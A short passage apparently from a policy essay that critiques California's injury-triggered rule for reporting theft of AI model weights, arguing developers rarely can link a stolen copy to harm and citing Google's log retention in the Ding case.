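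A reasonable argument for California's narrower rule is that large companies see unexplained traffic all the time, and an agency that received a report about each instance might overlook the serious ones. But the rule requires an injury, and a developer is unlikely to know enough to connect one to a theft. It would need to know that someone had copied its weights and that whoever caused the injury had used that copy. If the thief ran the model in private, the developer might have no evidence linking the copy to the injury, even if its own logs proved that the weights had been copied.

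A developer that keeps few records is also less likely to learn the facts that trigger these deadlines. If Google had kept logs for just 30 days, it would have known only about the files that Ding uploaded in December 2023.
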